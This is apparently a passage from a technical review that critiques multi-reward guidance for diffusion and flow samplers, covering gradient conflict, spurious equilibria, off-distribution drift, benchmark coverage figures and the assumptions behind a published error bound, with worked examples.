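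The same thing can happen on a line. Suppose each reward is the sum of two bumps of the form exp(−(x − c)²/4), with centres c at 0 and 6 for the first reward and at 0 and 8 for the second. At x = 0 both rewards peak, and their total is 2. At x = 7 the first gradient is −0.39 and the second is +0.39. The total there is only about 1.56, but a small move in either direction lowers it. A sample that starts to the right of about 3.3 moves towards 7 and never reaches the better point at 0.

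At this trap the conflict score is 2, the same as at the compromise between "happy" and "sad", so a user can't tell a false optimum from the best available one by the cosine alone. They would have to compare total rewards at different places, for example by running the sampler from several noise samples.

A sample can get trapped even when the rewards don't conflict. Yu and colleagues define a spurious minimum as any stable point of the energy other than the global optimum. This includes a low peak that both rewards share, where both gradients are zero. They say the guidance vanishes because non-zero gradients cancel, which fits their example but not every point that meets their definition.

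The definition also treats generation as a search for the maximum, but the stated goal is to sample from the reward-tilted target. If the base model's data are equally common at 0 and 7, the target density at 7 is still 64% of the density at 0, so a good sampler should often finish at 7. A sample at 7 is clearly a failure only after both rewards are multiplied by 10, which reduces the figure to 1.2%.

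Part of the problem comes from using the reward at one predicted endpoint in place of the value function. *Are we really tilting?* shows that exact guidance weights each cluster of data by its reward, so a distant cluster with a high reward can still attract a sample. When the sampler estimates guidance from one randomly drawn endpoint, that endpoint usually lies in the cluster nearest the sample, so better clusters elsewhere have almost no influence, even when there is only one reward.

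Yu and colleagues connect the trap with erratic movement, and their plots of a two-dimensional benchmark show irregular paths around it. Cancellation alone doesn't explain the irregularity, because a sample that takes small steps up a fixed, smooth reward climbs steadily and comes to rest. The path becomes irregular only if the steps are also too long for the local curvature, or the predicted endpoint changes quickly as x_t moves. For example, with a step size of 1, each step on the "happy" and "sad" pair multiplies x by −1, so the sample swings between 0.1 and −0.1. If both rewards also rise slowly along a second coordinate, the sample zigzags along that coordinate. Repeating the benchmark with more, shorter steps would show how much of the irregularity comes from the step size.

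The erratic paths in their maze experiments are a separate matter, because each finished sample there is itself a route. With plug-in guidance, some routes have sharp kinks or jump across obstacles. A single obstacle can cause a jump without any conflict between rewards. Its reward pushes each waypoint away from its centre, so if a route runs through the centre, the waypoints before it move back and those after it move forward, leaving a gap in the route with the obstacle inside it.

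### What "energy dissipation" measures

Yu and colleagues describe the loss of guidance in a trap as energy dissipation, the quantity ΔE introduced earlier. Its formula follows from expanding two squares. If a_j is the length of g_j, the squared sum of the lengths is

(Σa_j)² = Σa_j² + 2·Σ_{j<k} a_j·a_k

The squared length of the summed gradient has the same terms, except that each product also contains a cosine:

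‖Σg_j‖² = Σa_j² + 2·Σ_{j<k} a_j·a_k·cos φ_jk

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2·Σ_{j<k} a_j·a_k·(1 − cos φ_jk), which is ΔE.

For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so the square of their summed lengths is 4. Their vector sum is (0.2, 0.6), which has a squared length of 0.4, so the two squares differ by 3.6. The cosine between the gradients is −0.8, so the formula also gives 2 × 1.8 = 3.6.

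The identity is exact, but despite its name, no physical energy leaves the system. The sampler also has no store of energy that runs down over time. The summed gradient is only shorter than it could be, and a user can restore its length by raising λ_t unless the sum is exactly zero. In the example above, multiplying the sum by about 3.2 restores its length to 2 but does not change its direction.

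High dissipation doesn't mean a sample is in a bad place either. For "happy" and "sad", the dissipation between −3 and 3 is 36 − 4x², which is greatest at x = 0, where the total reward is highest. A sampler that reduced dissipation would move away from this best compromise towards one of the two extremes. Under further assumptions, Yu and colleagues also use dissipation to bound the error of guided sampling.

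### Few steps, and less chance to recover

Yu and colleagues contrast a sampler with an optimiser that makes thousands of updates, and the difference shows even in one dimension. They use 100 Euler steps for both mazes and faces. If guidance has a strength of 1 and each step covers a hundredth of the run, the "happy" and "sad" pair multiplies x by 0.98 per step. A sample that starts at 2 is still at 0.27 when generation ends, whereas an optimiser taking 10,000 steps of the same size would end up effectively at 0. If the gradients nearly cancel for 30 of the sampler's 100 steps, it has only 70 left to make progress.

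Each sampling step computes new gradients at the current state, so later guidance can correct some of an earlier shortfall. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also allows several gradient steps at the same sampling time before the sample moves on. Its algorithm divides the guidance strength equally among these steps, so the extra steps don't increase the total strength, but each uses a gradient from the latest position. This should reduce overshoot in particular, which matters because the method needs as few as 3 network evaluations, compared with the usual 50 to 100, and each move is therefore longer.

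Corrections can also come after the main features of an image have settled. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *Ctrl-Z Sampling* that once the early steps have produced a flawed overall structure, later steps mostly sharpen details. An early conflict over composition may therefore do lasting damage to the image, even if the rewards agree later.

More gradient steps help a sample that is moving slowly in the right direction, but they don't move one out of a stable false optimum. The comparison with training supports what Yu and colleagues say about weakened guidance more than what they say about traps.

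### What can free a stalled sample

The base velocity still acts at a point where the reward gradients cancel. Yu and colleagues write the sampler's movement as base velocity plus guidance, yet they place its end states at stable points of the reward energy alone. This is correct only if the base velocity is negligible there. In the two-bump example, with a guidance strength of 1, a base velocity of −0.3 moves the resting point from 7 to about 6.2. To the left of 7, guidance pushes back with at most about 0.54, so a steady base velocity of −0.6 would carry the sample out of the trap. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the velocity needed to escape tenfold, so stronger guidance makes the trap harder to leave.

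The balance point also moves during sampling. The predicted endpoint depends on t, so the reward gradients at a given x_t change even if the sample stays still. A stall may therefore be temporary, although the run may end before the sample recovers.

Random noise can also free a stalled sample. A sampler can inject noise at each step and compensate with an additional push along the base model's score. The noise spreads samples out and the push draws them back together, so without guidance their distribution at each time is the same as it would be without the noise, as *Are we really tilting?* explains. Almost any disturbance frees a sample balanced on a ridge, but a sample in the trap at 7 has to get past 3.3 to escape, which becomes much less likely as the rewards grow.

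Noise is also weakest near the end of the run. For exact guidance, *Are we really tilting?* uses a noise level of √(2(1 − t)/t), which falls from 1.41 halfway through the run to 0.14 at t = 0.99. The DPS sampler that Porteous and colleagues studied also injects noise, but its samples still chattered in the final steps.

A sampler can instead return to an earlier, noisier state. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such restarts as a way to escape poor local results. Mao and colleagues use them only when a sample appears to be stuck. Their method scores the predicted endpoint after each early step. If the score hasn't improved, it adds enough noise to go back one step, generates several alternatives and keeps the best. If none is good enough, it goes back further. This produced better images than other search methods with similar numbers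 of network evaluations. The method needs only reward scores, so it has no opposing gradients to cancel. However, the experiments tested samples stuck under a single quality score, not conflict between rewards.

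## Why do guided samples drift away from the data?

A stalled sample can still be a plausible face with the wrong expression. Off-distribution drift is a separate failure in which a sample leaves the region of the base model's data, and even a single reward can cause it.

### One reward and a flat subspace

In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case where all the data lie in a flat subspace, like dots on a sheet of paper in a room. They took the reward's gradient at the noisy sample, not at the predicted endpoint, and chose a reward whose gradient g points straight out of the subspace.

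Guo and colleagues split the base model's score into two perpendicular parts. One moves a sample within the subspace, and the other pulls it back towards the subspace. The reward gradient opposes this pull at every step. Solving for the average position, they find that finished samples end up outside the subspace, displaced along g by more than e^(−5/2)·b0, or about 0.08·b0, where b0 is the minimum guidance strength.

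The bound depends on a mismatch in the proof. Guo and colleagues write the reverse process for a constant noise rate but use a noise schedule for a changing rate. When the two match, the pull toward the data grows without limit as the noise disappears, and it cancels any bounded push by the end of the run.

A flow model behaves in the same way. If the model is exact, its predicted endpoint always lies in the subspace, so a sample at distance m from the subspace has a base velocity of m/(1 − t) back towards it. Under a steady outward push b, the distance is

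m = b·(1 − t)·ln(1/(1 − t))

It peaks at 0.37·b at t = 0.63 and returns to zero at t = 1, so even the raw gradient does no lasting damage in this idealised setting.

However, a trained network is not exact, and the push takes samples to regions where the network had little training data. At time t, the noise in the training points has a standard deviation of 1 − t in each direction out of the subspace. With b = 1, the guided sample is 2.3 of these standard deviations out at t = 0.9 and 4.6 at t = 0.99, although its distance from the subspace is shrinking. The sample can return to the subspace only if the network's velocities are right for inputs that almost never appeared in training. *ManifoldGD* (2026) notes that the base density becomes so concentrated near the end of sampling that even a small component pointing away from the data greatly reduces the sample's likelihood.

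Simulations by Guo and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained a network on data from a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, and measured the ratio of the length of each sample's off-subspace part to that of its on-subspace part. Guidance along the raw gradient direction gave a much larger ratio than their remedy did.

Their remedy is to differentiate the reward at the predicted endpoint with respect to x_t, as plug-in guidance already does. For data in a flat subspace, the exact predicted endpoint depends only on the part of x_t inside the subspace. Moving x_t perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change the endpoint or its reward, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Methods that stop the gradient at the endpoint, as Clémente and colleagues did, lose this protection against drift.

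The guarantee doesn't cover curved data or an inexact network, and it doesn't stop a sample from moving far along the subspace to where there are no data. Guo and colleagues also tried their guidance on Stable Diffusion with a single reward, which came from an image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. Even with this remedy in place, the pictures lost their detailed backgrounds and became more abstract as the reward rose.

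### How drift feeds on itself

Once a sample is far from the training data, the network's velocity there is less reliable, and so is the predicted endpoint. The reward is then computed on an inaccurate prediction of the final image, and its gradient can push the sample further from the data. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon, 2026) similarly describes how sampling error builds up as the guided states move away from the unguided ones, and artefacts appear in the finished image.

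When a separate guidance strength was tuned for each sampling step to minimize a single guidance loss, the images on some tasks first moved closer to the originals, then away from them as tuning continued. This typically happened with 100 sampling steps but not with 25. Accumulation over more steps could explain the difference, but having 100 separate strengths also gives the tuning more freedom to exploit the loss.

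How much the predicted endpoint suffers depends partly on what the network learned to output. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, compare networks that predict the noise, the velocity or the clean image. Converting the output into x̂1 multiplies the network's error by

- (1 − t)/t if it predicts noise
- 1 − t if it predicts velocity
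- 1 if it predicts the clean image.

At t = 0.05, an error in the noise becomes 19 times larger. Lee and Lee rank clean-image prediction as the safest, but by these factors alone velocity would rank first, since its factor never exceeds 1. Their ranking must also be justified by the size of the original errors. Noise fills every dimension of the space, and so does velocity, because it contains the noise. Images occupy far fewer dimensions, so they should be easier to predict accurately.

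Lee and Lee tested this with data on two crossed lines, placed in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They trained otherwise identical networks to predict the clean image, the velocity or the noise, and guided each with one classifier. They counted a sample as on the data if its distance from the lines was within the range that covers 95% of real points, so a perfect sampler would score about 95%. In 512 dimensions, the clean-image network scored 93.3%, the velocity network 21.5% and the noise network 0.5%.

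Guidance may not explain the whole gap. The networks were only 256 units wide, so they may have represented 512 dimensions of noise poorly even without guidance. Lee and Lee cite an unguided comparison of image models in which predicting noise did far worse than predicting the clean image. Running the crossed-lines test without guidance would show how much drift the classifier added.

Lee and Lee's image experiments are clearer on this point, because they vary the guidance strength within one model. PixelFlow, a velocity-predicting image model, generated images of birds under guidance from a species classifier. Lee and Lee then measured the distance between these images and real photographs of the target species. The distance fell from 44.1 without the classifier to 36.2 with moderate guidance, but rose to 47.7 with strong guidance, so the strongly guided images were farther from the photographs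 than the unguided ones.

Reward models can worsen the drift by giving high scores to unrealistic images. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that fine, high-frequency patterns can raise PickScore, the human-preference reward, while the image visibly collapses. The images came from optimising the sampler's noise, so they are evidence about the reward model, not about stepwise guidance. *MIRA* (2025) also studies noise optimisation and attributes such reward hacking to a shift in the output distribution. It adds a penalty that keeps images close to the base model's distribution, and people preferred its results to those of earlier methods in 80.3% of direct comparisons.

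### What a second reward may add

A second reward can increase drift even if the two gradients agree perfectly, because it can increase the total guidance strength. A fair test of whether conflict increases drift therefore has to control for total guidance strength.

Opposing gradients can also cancel the useful part of the guidance, which runs along the data, and leave the part that leads away from the data. Suppose two rewards have gradients (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3), where the first coordinate runs along the data and the second leads away from it. Each gradient points mostly along the data. Their cosine similarity is −0.83, and their sum is (0, 0.6), which points directly away from the data.

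Conflict does not itself increase the outward push, since two copies of (1, 0.3) add up to (2, 0.6), which has an outward component of 0.6 without any conflict. But if the sampler rescales the conflicting sum to a fixed length, or a user raises the guidance strength because the sample seems stuck, all of the added strength goes into the outward push. When the gradients have no outward component, conflict can reduce drift, because a shorter sum gives the base model more influence over the sample.

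Rewards that favour different clusters of data can also hold a sample between them, for instance at a spurious equilibrium. The base velocity may not move it out at first. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) points out that even a perfectly trained velocity is an average, so it can point into the empty region between clusters. An exact flow followed in small enough steps still ends on the data, but a guided sample may not if the rewards hold it in the gap until too late in the run.

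### Three clusters and two classifiers

The correct answer is known in the two-dimensional benchmark of Yu and colleagues. Their base model learned to turn a standard Gaussian into three equally common clusters, centred at (8, 8), (8, −8) and (0, 10). Each cluster is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Two classifiers serve as rewards, and each labels every point 0 or 1.

The clusters have the label pairs [0, 0], [1, 0] and [1, 1], and no data have the pair [0, 1]. Yu and colleagues treat [1, 0] as the case with severe gradient conflict. They generated 10,000 samples for each setting and reported two measures, each averaged over five random seeds. Posterior coverage is the share of samples within two standard deviations of the centre of a cluster with the requested labels. Classifier satisfaction is the average probability that the classifiers assign to those labels.

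| Requested labels | Clusters that qualify | Coverage with plug-in guidance | Classifier satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label 0 | 1 | 95.1% | 100% |
| First label 1 | 2 | 91.5% | 100% |
| Second label 0 | 2 | 90.8% | 100% |
| Second label 1 | 1 | 89.9% | 99.87% |
| [0, 0] | 1 | 94.0% | 100% |
| [1, 0] | 1 | 71.7% | 89.56% |
| [1, 1] | 1 | 89.0% | 99.87% |

The drop at [1, 0] is large, and the samples there also do worse on the rewards. This suggests that the samples stopped before reaching the right cluster or went to a wrong one. Reward hacking is a less likely explanation because it would leave classifier satisfaction high while coverage fell.

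Yu and colleagues describe nearly 30% of the samples at [1, 0] as having drifted off the data. Coverage cannot show that they drifted, because it also counts a sample as a miss if it sits in the middle of a wrong cluster, where data are plentiful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge, when defining the measure, that a low score may mean either drift or biased sampling. Their plots show some samples outside all the clusters, but the share is unknown. Measuring the distance from each sample to the nearest cluster centre, whatever that centre's labels, would separate the two kinds of error.

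Landing in a wrong cluster is a particular risk when the target is [1, 0]. The first classifier alone is enough to identify the right cluster for [0, 0], and the second is enough for [1, 1]. For [1, 0], each classifier alone also accepts one of the wrong clusters, so the sampler has to combine the two to find the target. This hard setting therefore differs from the easy ones in more than the angle between the gradients.

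### A perfect sampler would score 86.5%

Even a perfect sampler would not reach 100% coverage, so a coverage of 71.7% does not mean that 28.3% of samples went wrong. For a round two-dimensional Gaussian, the probability of falling within r standard deviations of the centre is 1 − e^(−r²/2). With r = 2 this is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86.5%. The same value applies when two well-separated clusters qualify. In both cases, we assume that the classifiers are confident throughout a qualifying cluster, so that the rewards hardly change its shape.

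The shortfall at [1, 0] is therefore about 15 percentage points rather than 28. The share of samples that never reached the right cluster is probably somewhat larger, between about 17% and 24%, depending on how tightly the others gathered. If the others were spread out correctly, about 83% of samples arrived, because 0.83 × 86.5% gives 71.7%. If they were as bunched as at [0, 0], where coverage was 94.0%, only about 76% arrived.

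The other six scores are all above 86.5%. The standard error for 10,000 samples is only about 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the difference, and the samples must lie too close to the centres. If they form a round Gaussian around the right centre, a coverage of 94.0% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 instead of 1. Higher coverage is not always better, because a sampler that placed every sample exactly at the centre would score 100%.

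The bunching also appears with single rewards, so it doesn't require conflict. *Are we really tilting?* derives a similar effect for one Gaussian cluster and one reward that falls with the squared distance from a target, assuming an exact base model and infinitely short steps. In this Gaussian case, its one-endpoint estimate of the guidance equals, on average, the reward gradient at the predicted endpoint, so the result applies to plug-in guidance too.

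In one dimension, with a data variance of 1 and the reward −(x − a)², exact guidance would move the mean 67% of the way to the target a and reduce the variance to 0.33. Plug-in guidance moves the mean 108% of the way, past the target, and reduces the variance to 0.14. For equally spread Gaussian data, the paper corrects this by weakening the reward while the endpoint is still uncertain. In tests with the image model FLUX.1, uncorrected guidance towards blue washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while the weakened version kept it.

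Yu and colleagues' classifiers are not quadratic rewards, so these figures don't carry over directly. The base model might also produce clusters that are too tight before any guidance. Scoring unguided samples by their distance from the nearest centre would show whether it does. Also reporting coverage at one standard deviation, where a perfect sampler scores 39.3%, would make bunching easier to detect.

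### Measuring drift when the density is unknown

No formula gives the true density of portraits or robot motions, so researchers use substitute measures. For the edited portraits, Yu and colleagues measured identity similarity, which compares the edited face with the original, and LPIPS, which measures perceived difference from the original. They also used CLIP-IQA, which rates visual quality without reference to the original. Plain guidance can be compared with the samplers FlowGrad, which optimises the whole sampling path, and GLASS-FKS, which runs many candidates and favours the promising ones.

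| Sampler | Identity similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIP-IQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGrad | 0.677 | 0.203 | 0.495 |
| Plug-in guidance | 0.543 | 0.217 | 0.535 |
| GLASS-FKS | 0.329 | 0.313 | 0.586 |

CLIP-IQA ranks the three samplers in the opposite order to identity similarity and LPIPS. Those two measure how far a sample is from one photograph, rather than from photographs in general. An untouched portrait would score perfectly on both, while a realistic picture of a different person would score badly on identity without having drifted from the data. GLASS-FKS may have produced pictures of this second kind. CLIP-IQA avoids this problem, but it relies on CLIP, as the rewards do, so an artefact that wrongly raises the reward may also raise the quality score.

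For robots, the usual substitute is task success. Yu and colleagues' base model stacked one cube on another in every test, but success fell to 12% with plug-in guidance around two new obstacles. Some failures were erratic spinning or tangled paths, which are signs of drift, but a robot can also move normally and miss its goal. The success rate combines the two kinds of failure, though Yu and colleagues mark them separately in their pictures.

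A high success rate can also hide errors. In the maze tests, GLASS-FKS reached the goal every time in all four settings, but between 22% and 44% of its routes ran into the maze's own walls. However, not every departure from the training data is a fault, since a robot trained without obstacles has to move in a new way to get around one.

*Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) relates drift to the continuity equation, which describes how a velocity field moves probability without creating or destroying any. An added velocity g leaves the base density p_t unchanged only if ∇·(p_t·g) = 0. This condition is too strict as a test of reward guidance, which is meant to change the density, so even exact guidance towards the reward-tilted target would fail it.

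Comparing whole sets of images comes closer to measuring drift. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average features of two sets and how those features vary. The score depends heavily on the choice of reference set. Lee and Lee found that two bird generators with the same classifier accuracy, about 26.6%, had almost equal distances from general photographs (6.9 and 6.7) but different distances from photographs of the target species (32.9 and 38.1). Only two of the 17 papers on guidance methods that Lee and Lee surveyed reported a measure designed to detect drift.

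Precision and recall can also detect bunching. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated set covers. In Lee and Lee's tests on bird images, the noise-predicting model had the highest precision but lower recall than the clean-image model, and under strong guidance it repeated similar poses and dark backgrounds. It would have ranked first on precision alone, just as samples that crowd around a centre score higher on coverage.

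All these comparisons need real examples that satisfy the rewards. Photographs of a given bird species are easy to collect, but portraits that are both sad and happy are much rarer, so the reference set is likely to be weakest where rewards conflict.

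## Does gradient conflict cause the error, or only accompany it?

In the three-cluster benchmark, plug-in guidance did worst on the pair of labels that Yu and colleagues describe as the case of severe conflict. They also give a theorem that sets an upper bound on the distance between the guided samples and the reward-tilted target, and one term of the bound grows with the angle between the reward gradients. The actual error can be far below an upper bound, so even a correct theorem of this kind wouldn't show that conflict causes the error. The proof also relies on two assumptions that fail in very simple cases.

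### The bound

The theorem measures error as W², the squared Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average squared distance that the samples would have to move to match the target. The bound has three terms:

W² ≲ coupling shift + misalignment + local approximation

coupling shift = C·∫E[(P − 1)²] dt

misalignment = G(G − 1)·μ²·∫E[1 − cos φ] dt

local approximation = G·∫E[(λσd / exp(r(x̂1)))²·(C1 + C2)] dt

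The integrals run from t = 0 to t = 1, and ≲ means "at most a constant times". C, C1 and C2 depend on the base model.

The coupling shift depends on P, the factor by which the pairing of noise and data has to change when the rewards make some data more likely. If training paired noise and data at random, the two are independent, so reweighting the data doesn't change the noise distribution. P can then stay at 1, and the coupling shift is zero. The shift matters for models trained on deliberately matched pairs.

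In the misalignment term, G is the number of rewards, μ is the length of each reward's guidance (assumed equal for all) and cos φ is the average cosine over all pairs. With two rewards, the integrand is 0 when the gradients are aligned, 2μ² when they are perpendicular and 4μ² when they are opposite.

The local approximation term covers the error from evaluating a reward only at the predicted endpoint. It grows with the curvature of the exponentiated reward (λ), the remaining uncertainty about the finished sample (σ) and the number of dimensions (d). It shrinks where the predicted endpoint already scores well. This error occurs even with a single reward, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) calls it the Jensen gap. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) bounds part of it by splitting the reward into its average given x_t and a random remainder. That analysis does not involve the angle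 between reward gradients.

The factor G(G − 1) in the bound rises from 2 with two rewards to 30 with six, which suggests that many rewards are much worse than two. In the maze tests of Yu and colleagues, plug-in guidance succeeded 16% of the time with two random obstacles and 12% with six clustered ones. If each obstacle counts as a reward, that is a small drop for a fifteenfold increase in the factor. But the comparison is weak evidence against the bound, because success was already so low with two obstacles and an upper limit doesn't predict any particular failure rate.

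### How the cosine enters the proof

The proof first bounds W² by the squared difference between the ideal and the actual guidance, averaged over samples and summed over time. As written, this step does not account for how a small difference can grow after it arises. Suppose the velocity at x is 3x and guidance adds a constant error ε. By t = 1 the sample is off by (e³ − 1)/3 times ε, or about 6.4ε, so the squared error is about 40 times what the inequality allows. A correct version needs a factor that grows exponentially with how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. The sign ≲ can absorb this factor as a constant, but with rugged rewards it could be the main reason the error is large.

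Yu and colleagues then get from the ideal guidance to plug-in guidance in three replacements:

1. They replace the ideal guidance with g, the exact guidance for the total reward when the pairing stays fixed.
2. They replace g with S = g_1 + … + g_G, where each g_j is now the exact guidance for one reward alone.
3. They replace each of these exact terms with its plug-in version.

Each replacement produces one term of the bound, and the cosine enters at the second. Its squared error is

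‖g − S‖² = ‖g‖² − 2·g·S + ‖S‖²

A footnote in the appendix simplifies this with two "structural assumptions", that ‖g‖ equals the sum of the separate lengths ‖g_j‖ and that g·S = ‖S‖². This leaves (Σ‖g_j‖)² − ‖S‖², the energy dissipation described earlier. For gradients of equal length, it equals G(G − 1)·μ²·(1 − cos φ).

Neither assumption comes with an argument. The first requires the exact guidance to be as strong where the rewards conflict as it would be if they all agreed, so any cancellation between their gradients counts as error by assumption.

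Together, the assumptions imply an odd ideal guidance when the two guidance terms have equal length. To satisfy both conditions, g must then be S plus a vector of a certain length perpendicular to S. The only such vectors in the plane of g_1 and g_2 are 2g_1 and 2g_2. The ideal guidance would therefore have to double one reward's guidance and ignore the other's, or point partly in a direction that neither reward favours. Doubling one and dropping the other would not suit a user who asked for both "sad" and "happy".

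The conflict score also measures a different angle from the one in the proof. The proof uses the exact guidance terms for the separate rewards, while the score uses plug-in gradients. The two angles can be very different when x̂1 is a poor stand-in for the finished samples.

### What the sum leaves out

The error of the second replacement can be written down without either assumption. Let V1 and V2 be the value functions of the two rewards, and V12 the value function of their sum. By the definition of covariance,

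V12 − V1 − V2 = log(1 + Cov(e^r1, e^r2) / (E[e^r1]·E[e^r2]))

All averages are over the endpoints that could follow from x_t. Exact guidance follows the gradient of V12, so adding the separate exact terms leaves out the gradient of the right-hand side with respect to x_t.

The covariance is positive if endpoints that score high on one reward tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on it. The error depends only on how the fraction inside the logarithm varies between neighbouring states. If the fraction is the same at all of them, its gradient is zero and the sum is exact, however strongly the rewards are related.

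Researchers who combine whole diffusion models have met the same problem. They sometimes want samples from the product of two models' densities, which is high only where both models assign high density. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) showed why adding the models' scores at every step doesn't produce such samples. The sampler needs the score of the product after noise has been added to it, but the sum is the score of a different distribution, the product of two densities that each received noise separately. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) explains that adding noise and taking a product do not commute. *CMAD* (2026) traces the discrepancy to moving a logarithm inside an integral.

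The two distributions are the same when no noise is left. Du and colleagues therefore attribute the error to the sampler, not the models. They let the sample settle at each noise level by taking several small random steps, guided by the summed scores, before reducing the noise. The sample then follows a different sequence of distributions from the usual one, but the sequence still ends at the correct product. The sequence for plug-in guidance also ends at the correct distribution, because x̂1 equals x_t at t = 1. With enough settling, plug-in guidance would sample from the right target whatever the cosines were along the way, although settling can take impractically long when the target has widely separated clusters.

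*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the sum is exact for models that each alter their own set of coordinates, provided that the sets are independent of one another. Gaussian noise is added to each coordinate separately, so the sets stay independent. For rewards, this would mean that "curly hair" and "happy" depend on separate, independent features of the portrait. Their gradients are then perpendicular and their conflict score is 1, so the bound adds 2μ² at every moment even though the error is zero.

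In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found another case while predicting what a model fine-tuned on a new reward would generate. They average the predicted endpoints of models already fine-tuned on other rewards, using weights that sum to 1, and derive the term that the average leaves out. That term is zero if the fine-tuned models are Gaussians with the same covariance, even if their means differ, and it approaches zero as the noise does.

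At the other extreme, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) shows that adding noise makes nearly composable distributions more composable, which suggests that summed scores are accurate early in sampling too. The early predicted endpoint may still be inaccurate. In a flow, the factor (1 − t)/t that converts score guidance into velocity is also very large near t = 0, so a vanishing score error can still produce a substantial velocity error.

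An exact correction exists for more general combinations. In *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Mattar and Freedman (2026) run many samples in parallel under any shared velocity and give each a weight that changes along the way. From time to time they copy samples with high weights and drop those with low ones. For each model, the weight formula includes the inner product of the model's score with the difference between its own velocity and the shared one. The formula also includes the rate at which each velocity field spreads samples apart, but it has no separate cosine term. For overlapping Gaussians, where the correct answer is known, their samples closely matched it.

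### Opposite gradients without error

Suppose the base model's data follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the two rewards are 2x and −2x. Their gradients always point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 and the conflict score is 2, its maximum. The total reward is zero everywhere, so the target is the base distribution and the correct guidance is zero.

Guidance for the reward 2x alone pushes right, and guidance for −2x pushes left by the same amount, so their sum is zero at every state. Plug-in guidance also cancels exactly, so the samples are as good as the base model's.

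The covariance of the two exponentiated rewards is far from zero in this example. If s² is the variance of the possible endpoints given x_t, then V12 − V1 − V2 = −4s². But s² depends only on time, so the gradient of this difference with respect to x_t is zero. This is the Gaussian case that Hamidieh and colleagues identified, because a linear reward shifts a Gaussian's mean without changing its variance.

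When noise and data are paired at random, the misalignment term in the bound of Yu and colleagues adds up to 4π (about 12.6) over the run, yet the error is zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the worst possible cosine can occur without any error. The first structural assumption fails here, since it would require the length of the exact guidance to equal the sum of the lengths of the two opposing terms.

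### Aligned gradients with error

Now suppose that only two finished samples are possible, −1 and +1, and that both rewards are r = x. They are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the conflict score is 0. Let p be the probability, at the current state, that the sample ends at +1. Then

V1 = V2 = log(p·e + (1 − p)·e⁻¹)

V12 = log(p·e² + (1 − p)·e⁻²)

All guidance works by changing p, so derivatives with respect to p are enough to compare the methods. At p = 1/2, the derivative of V1 is 2·tanh 1, and the two separate terms add up to 4·tanh 1 ≈ 3.05. The derivative of V12 is 2·tanh 2 ≈ 1.93, so the sum is 58% too strong. Plug-in guidance is worse still, because the reward at the predicted endpoint is 2p − 1 and two copies give a derivative of 4.

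When p = 1/2, guidance shifts the predicted endpoint by half these amounts. The correct shift is from 0 to 0.96, close to +1 because most samples should end there. The separately exact terms shift it to 1.52, and plug-in guidance shifts it to 2. Both endpoints lie beyond every point in the data, even though the two rewards agree completely.

Each reward alone already moves most of the available probability to +1, so the second copy can't move that same probability again. Unlike a plain sum, the covariance formula accounts for this overlap.

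The example contradicts a step of the proof. Yu and colleagues treat aligned gradients as a separate case in which the second replacement causes no error, but here that replacement changes the guidance from 1.93 to 3.05. The local approximation term can't always account for this error. If both rewards are instead log(2 + x), which is 0 at −1 and about 1.10 at +1, the exponentiated reward is a straight line. Its curvature is therefore zero, and plug-in guidance is exact for each reward separately. With random pairing, all three terms of the bound are then zero, but at p = 1/2 the summed guidance is 2 and the correct value is 1.6.

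### Plug-in guidance depends only on the total

The sum g_1 + g_2 is the gradient of r1 + r2 at the predicted endpoint, however one divides the total into parts.

Adding any function h to the first reward and subtracting it from the second leaves their total unchanged, so a sampler that starts from the same noise takes the same path and produces the same image. But the cosine between the two gradients can change greatly. In the portrait example, the gradients were (1, −2) for "sad" and (0, 3) for "happy", with a conflict score of 1.89. If h is half the "happy" reward minus half the "sad" reward, both rewards become their average, both gradients become (0.5, 0.5) and the score falls to 0. If h has the gradient (10, 0), the gradients become (11, −2) and (−10, 3), and the score rises to 1.99.

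Even a single reward r can produce conflict if it is split into r + h and −h. As h grows, the misalignment term grows without limit, while every sample and its error stay the same.

This is close to an ideal controlled experiment, because the conflict changes while everything else about the sampler stays fixed, and the outcome is the same. So in plug-in guidance, gradient conflict has no effect of its own. Traps and stalls come from the shape of the total reward. Conflict between the user's chosen rewards may explain why the total has that shape, but rewards that never conflict could produce the same total.

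How the total reward is divided still matters for what the user wants to know. A step can raise the average of the two rewards while lowering "sad", and whether it lowers "sad" depends on how that reward is defined. The cosine is informative about such trade-offs between named goals, but much less so about whether the samples match the reward-tilted target, which is what the theorem is about. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that treat the gradients differently before adding them, because their results depend on how the user divides the total.

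### Why the cosine can still be a useful warning

A low cosine can be a symptom of a bad endpoint estimate. In the example with two possible samples, −1 and +1, suppose the rewards are x and x − 2·sin(πx). Both rewards equal −1 at −1 and +1 at +1, so they agree on every sample that can occur. At the blurry midpoint x̂1 = 0, however, the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of about −5.3. The conflict score is 2, and plug-in guidance pushes the sample towards −1, which has the lower reward. The error comes from evaluating a rugged reward at a point that is not a real sample, and it would occur with the second reward alone. The score would still give a user good reason to distrust the guidance at that state.

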